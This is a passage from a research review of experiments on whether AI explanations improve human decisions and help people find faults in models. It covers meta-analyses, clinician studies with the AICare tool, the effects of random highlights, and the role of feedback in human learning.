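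A possible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would be encouraging for tools aimed at domain experts. But the bird and hotel review tasks differ in many other ways, and a proper test would compare experts with novices on the same task.

In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the results, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The averages were similar to the earlier ones. People with AI did better than people alone by an average effect size of 0.53 and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35, although the second comparison had only 171 effect sizes.

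Explanations seemed to matter this time, as people gained more from AI in the studies where it explained its output (p = 0.002). This doesn't contradict Haag's result, because the comparison is between different studies, and those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. Unlike a chart of input weights, a chatbot's explanation can include facts and arguments that the user hadn't thought of. It is reasonable to expect chatbot explanations to help more for this reason, but only experiments that add and remove the explanation can confirm it.

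### Random highlights

Guo and colleagues re-analysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations helped in only one. In the first experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. One group saw a heat map of the words that mattered most to the model, another saw two similar reviews, and a third saw randomly chosen words highlighted.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
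| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat map | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heat map | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

Random highlights contain no information about the model's reasons, yet they produced about 70% of the gain. The real heat map added only another 0.03, which is no more than the margin of error on either figure. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from seeing any highlights, even random ones.

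The highlights may have made people read more carefully. They may also have made the model look more credible, so that people followed its predictions more often. Following the model would improve accuracy if it detected deception better than they did, but the same highlights would also lead people to follow a bad model. If the experiment had compared only people who saw the real heat map with people who saw none, the whole 0.10 difference would have looked like evidence that people understood the explanation.

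Meaningless explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining image models, describes an experiment in which 1,150 online participants studied examples of a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict its decisions on other images. It reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at this than no explanation did. The difference between the two results makes sense, because trusting a model more can help someone get the right answer but not predict when the model will be wrong. Researchers who want to know what people have learned about a model should therefore ask them to predict its behaviour, including its mistakes.

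In the other experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, people decided whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01, and even explanations written by experts made no difference. Most people can already tell whether a review is positive, so the explanations could add little. In the deception task, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretically possible improvement, which left much more room for improvement.

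### Looking for faults in models

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately made some models faulty by adding artificial signals to the training data and making sure that those models relied on them. The signals acted as spurious correlations, which are patterns in the training data that have nothing to do with the task, like the hospital's label on an X-ray.

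"Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation" (Adebayo et al., 2022) tested whether explanations help users detect a model's reliance on spurious signals. The explanations showed which parts of the input, which concepts or which training examples had influenced the model. None worked well when the user didn't know which signal to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Explanations based on parts of the input also gave false alarms, sometimes pointing to a spurious signal that the model didn't use.

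This is a serious problem, since an analyst who already knows about a fault can test for it directly. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown faults, and it proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. But a good score would not be enough to show that an explanation helps people find faults, because explanations of sound and faulty models can differ in ways that a person won't notice.

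Domain experts might suspect faults in a model that would otherwise remain unknown. For example, a radiologist may know that hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to move, and so think to check whether a model is detecting the machine instead of the disease. This is a good argument for involving experts, but the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues did not test whether expert knowledge helps in this way.

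In the simulated audit by Guo and colleagues, descriptions of one or two internal features made no difference, and descriptions of five raised accuracy by only 0.04. The judge was a language model, so people might have made more or less use of the descriptions.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested 119 people with experience in machine learning. The participants examined census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, then answered questions about both. In a tenth of the records of high earners, the researchers had replaced the person's age with 38, the average. The data also recorded education twice, once as a category and once as a number.

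The control group had ordinary code and some hints, and had to make most charts themselves. Two other groups had ready-made charts showing how much each input mattered. The last two groups had interactive tools from Microsoft and Google, which let them change an input and see the new prediction.

People with the ready-made charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The interactive tools did not solve this problem, and people found them harder to use. Experience with machine learning or interpretability didn't seem to help either. People who were more sceptical and less confident tended to give more accurate answers.

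Some of the difference in time is the time it takes to write code. Writing code may also have taught the control group about the data. If so, the charts did harm by replacing useful work rather than by misleading people. The result is a reason for model specialists to be cautious about the charts, but it is weaker evidence about teachers or doctors, most of whom can't write the code and would have no way to examine the model without the charts.

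Reassuring information can also distract people from a fault. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), 83 online participants saw explanations of a model that discriminated by race or gender. One group saw a basic explanation, another also saw statistics about the model's accuracy, and a third saw further information as well. The added information led to unjustified support for the model. Accuracy statistics are relevant to whether a model works, but average accuracy can't rule out discrimination.

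Chatbots could make explanations more useful because people can ask about whatever they don't understand. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), 42 people with experience of making decisions at work predicted hourly bicycle rentals using a flawed model. The researchers had trained it on too little data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130. The model also learned some implausible patterns, such as more rentals in strong winds.

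All participants saw charts of how each input affected the prediction. Half could ask a chatbot about the charts, and the other half could read a set of questions and answers. They practised on 16 cases with feedback, then made new predictions without either aid. Finally, they answered multiple-choice questions about how the model worked and where it made large errors.

| Measure | Chatbot | Written answers | Comparison |
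| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers about how the model worked | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Correct answers about where it made large errors | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 101 | 98 | 121 for the model |

The chatbot made no significant difference. But the study had so few participants that the true effect on finding errors could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points worse to 13 points better, and 13 points would be a large improvement on 31%.

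Both groups beat the model, and everyday knowledge may well be the reason. Anyone who has ridden a bicycle knows that wind is unpleasant, so these participants had a little domain expertise. But Kruschel and colleagues had no group without the charts, so their experiment can't show whether the charts helped people apply this knowledge or whether the feedback alone was enough.

Other recent work on fault-finding is even smaller. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) concerns models that first identify concepts, such as parts of a bird, and then use them to make a prediction. In its six user-study sessions, computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious. This task is promising for domain experts because a bird specialist doesn't need to understand the model to see that a concept is irrelevant. However, the study didn't test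 how well specialists would do it.

### Experts and non-experts

There is little direct evidence on whether domain knowledge makes explanations more useful. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared senior and junior clinicians who used AICare, a tool that predicts patients' risks from their medical records. AICare charts how the risk changed between visits, lists the test results that affected the prediction most and adds a summary written by a language model.

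Sixteen clinicians took part in the study of AICare, 13 in kidney medicine and 3 in obstetrics. The kidney specialists assessed whether dialysis patients would die within a year, and the obstetricians assessed the risk of premature birth. Each clinician judged five real cases with AICare and five with an ordinary display of the same kind of records, and the order varied. The researchers knew what had happened to the patients and included cases that the model got wrong.

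They analysed accuracy only for the eight clinicians in one kidney department. Accuracy was 72.5% with AICare and 62.5% without it (p = 0.619). As each person judged five cases under each condition, these percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct judgements:

| Clinicians | With AICare | Without AICare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five senior | 20 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Three junior | 9 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
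| All eight | 29 of 40 | 25 of 40 |

The overall difference is only four judgements. The senior clinicians improved and the junior ones got worse, as one would hope if expertise helps people use explanations, but neither change was statistically significant. The groups are also hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues describe junior clinicians as having up to five years' experience, but only one of the eight people in this department fit that description. The other two juniors may have been nurses, who had 11 to 15 years' experience.

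The model alone was right in 80% of the department's ten cases, so the eight clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. The display without AICare lacked predictions as well as explanations, so even a clear improvement could have come from the predictions rather than the explanations.

Screen recordings of nine senior and three junior clinicians show that the senior ones inspected points on the risk chart about three and a half times as often as the junior ones, and compared past trends with current results about four times as often. With AICare, the senior clinicians took slightly longer per case (132 seconds instead of 114) and the junior clinicians took less time (75 seconds instead of 111), but neither change was significant. This fits the idea that experts use an explanation to check a model while less experienced people use it as a summary, though three junior clinicians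 are too few to establish it.

Participants also reported a lower workload and more confidence with AICare. The lower workload is a benefit if accuracy stays the same, but the extra confidence is less clearly a benefit without better evidence that decisions improved.

The meta-analyses don't settle whether people who know more about a task gain more from AI. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. In the 2026 update, people recruited through online crowdwork platforms gained less from AI than others did (p < 0.001). This could be because the others knew more about their tasks, but crowdworkers also tend to have less reason to care about the result.

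Knowing about AI is different from knowing the subject, and it may just make people more sceptical of AI suggestions, whether they are right or wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 283 people predict whether university students would drop out. Each person made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. When the AI disagreed with a correct choice, 32% of people with experience of AI changed their minds, compared with 40% of those without it. When the AI disagreed with a wrong choice, 47% of those with experience changed their minds, compared with 51% of those without it.

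### Why the effects are small

Many people hardly look at explanations. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study spent less than five seconds on them in 44.8% of cases. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed the instruction. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the case was the easiest in the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so there was little reason to read on. Participants generally spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them.

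Skipping an explanation when the AI agrees is a sensible way to save time on individual decisions, but it makes faults harder to find because a model can give the right answer for a bad reason. For example, an X-ray model that relies on the hospital's label will often agree with the radiologist, who will then have no reason to look at the explanation that reveals the problem. A tool for evaluating models should therefore ask users to check some of the cases where they and the model agree.

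Longer explanations got more attention, but they did not make people much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Among people without experience of AI, 77% of those whose first choice was wrong accepted a correct suggestion when it came with a written explanation, but 73% of those whose first choice was right also accepted a wrong one.

Kaur and colleagues attribute their results to satisficing, or accepting an answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. In their example, a model predicts that a 37-year-old passenger on the Titanic survived, and an analyst has to find a change that would reverse the prediction. Raising the age to 70 would not be enough, because the passenger travelled in first class, though it sounds right because older passengers were less likely to survive. Lowering the fare from about $53 to $10 sounds equally plausible and does reverse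 the prediction.

Both answers fit what people know about the disaster, and people won't be able to tell them apart from a quick look at a chart. Domain knowledge could even make this worse, because a doctor who sees "age" at the top of a list of risk factors may recognise it as medically reasonable and not check whether the model uses it correctly. It would help if the tool made the doctor state what the model should predict for a 40-year-old and a 70-year-old before showing the model's predictions.

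Explanations may also repeat what the expert already knows, which gives the expert no reason to change a decision. This seems to be why explanations made no difference to judgements about book and beer reviews. In the AICare study, a chief physician called the written recommendations "boilerplate", and an obstetrician found them poorly suited to a field where advice depends on the week of pregnancy.

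Repeating what the expert already knows is less of a problem when the aim is to evaluate the model. If a kidney model relies on the same test results as a kidney specialist, that is some evidence that the model is sound, even though the specialist learns nothing new about the patient. A study that measures only the accuracy of individual decisions would miss this benefit.

### Were the tests fair?

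Many of these experiments arguably gave explanations little chance to work. The participants were often lay people with nothing at stake, and some of the tasks left little room for improvement. In Spillner and colleagues' study, none of the participants who predicted student dropout were professional experts in student support. The paper also cites earlier research in which results on artificial tasks did not predict results on real decisions.

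Participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. Without it, people can't learn when the AI is reliable or which explanations suggest it is wrong.

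Feedback seemed to make a large difference when people also saw explanations. The average effect of combining the person and the AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was 0.30 with both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 with explanations but no feedback. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This suggests that people can use explanations well only after seeing them alongside the correct answers.

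The estimate of 0.30 comes from just 24 effect sizes, and its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment can show whether feedback is the cause.

The reply is a good reason not to apply the average of 0.09 to a cardiologist or a linguist, but it is not evidence that explanations help such people. Some of the results are also hard to attribute to lay participants or easy tasks. Kaur and colleagues recruited people who knew machine learning, and the ready-made charts were still associated with worse answers. Kruschel and colleagues provided feedback, practice and a bonus for accuracy, and participants still identified only about a third of the model's weak spots.

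Feedback would be easy to test in a tool for domain experts, because iScore already has thousands of summaries with experts' marks. One group of teachers could look at a summary and the model's explanation, say whether the model's score is too high or too low, and then see the experts' mark. A second group could do the same without seeing the mark. If the first group became better at finding scoring errors on new summaries, the feedback would be the likely reason. A third group that saw the marks but no explanations would show whether the explanations helped.
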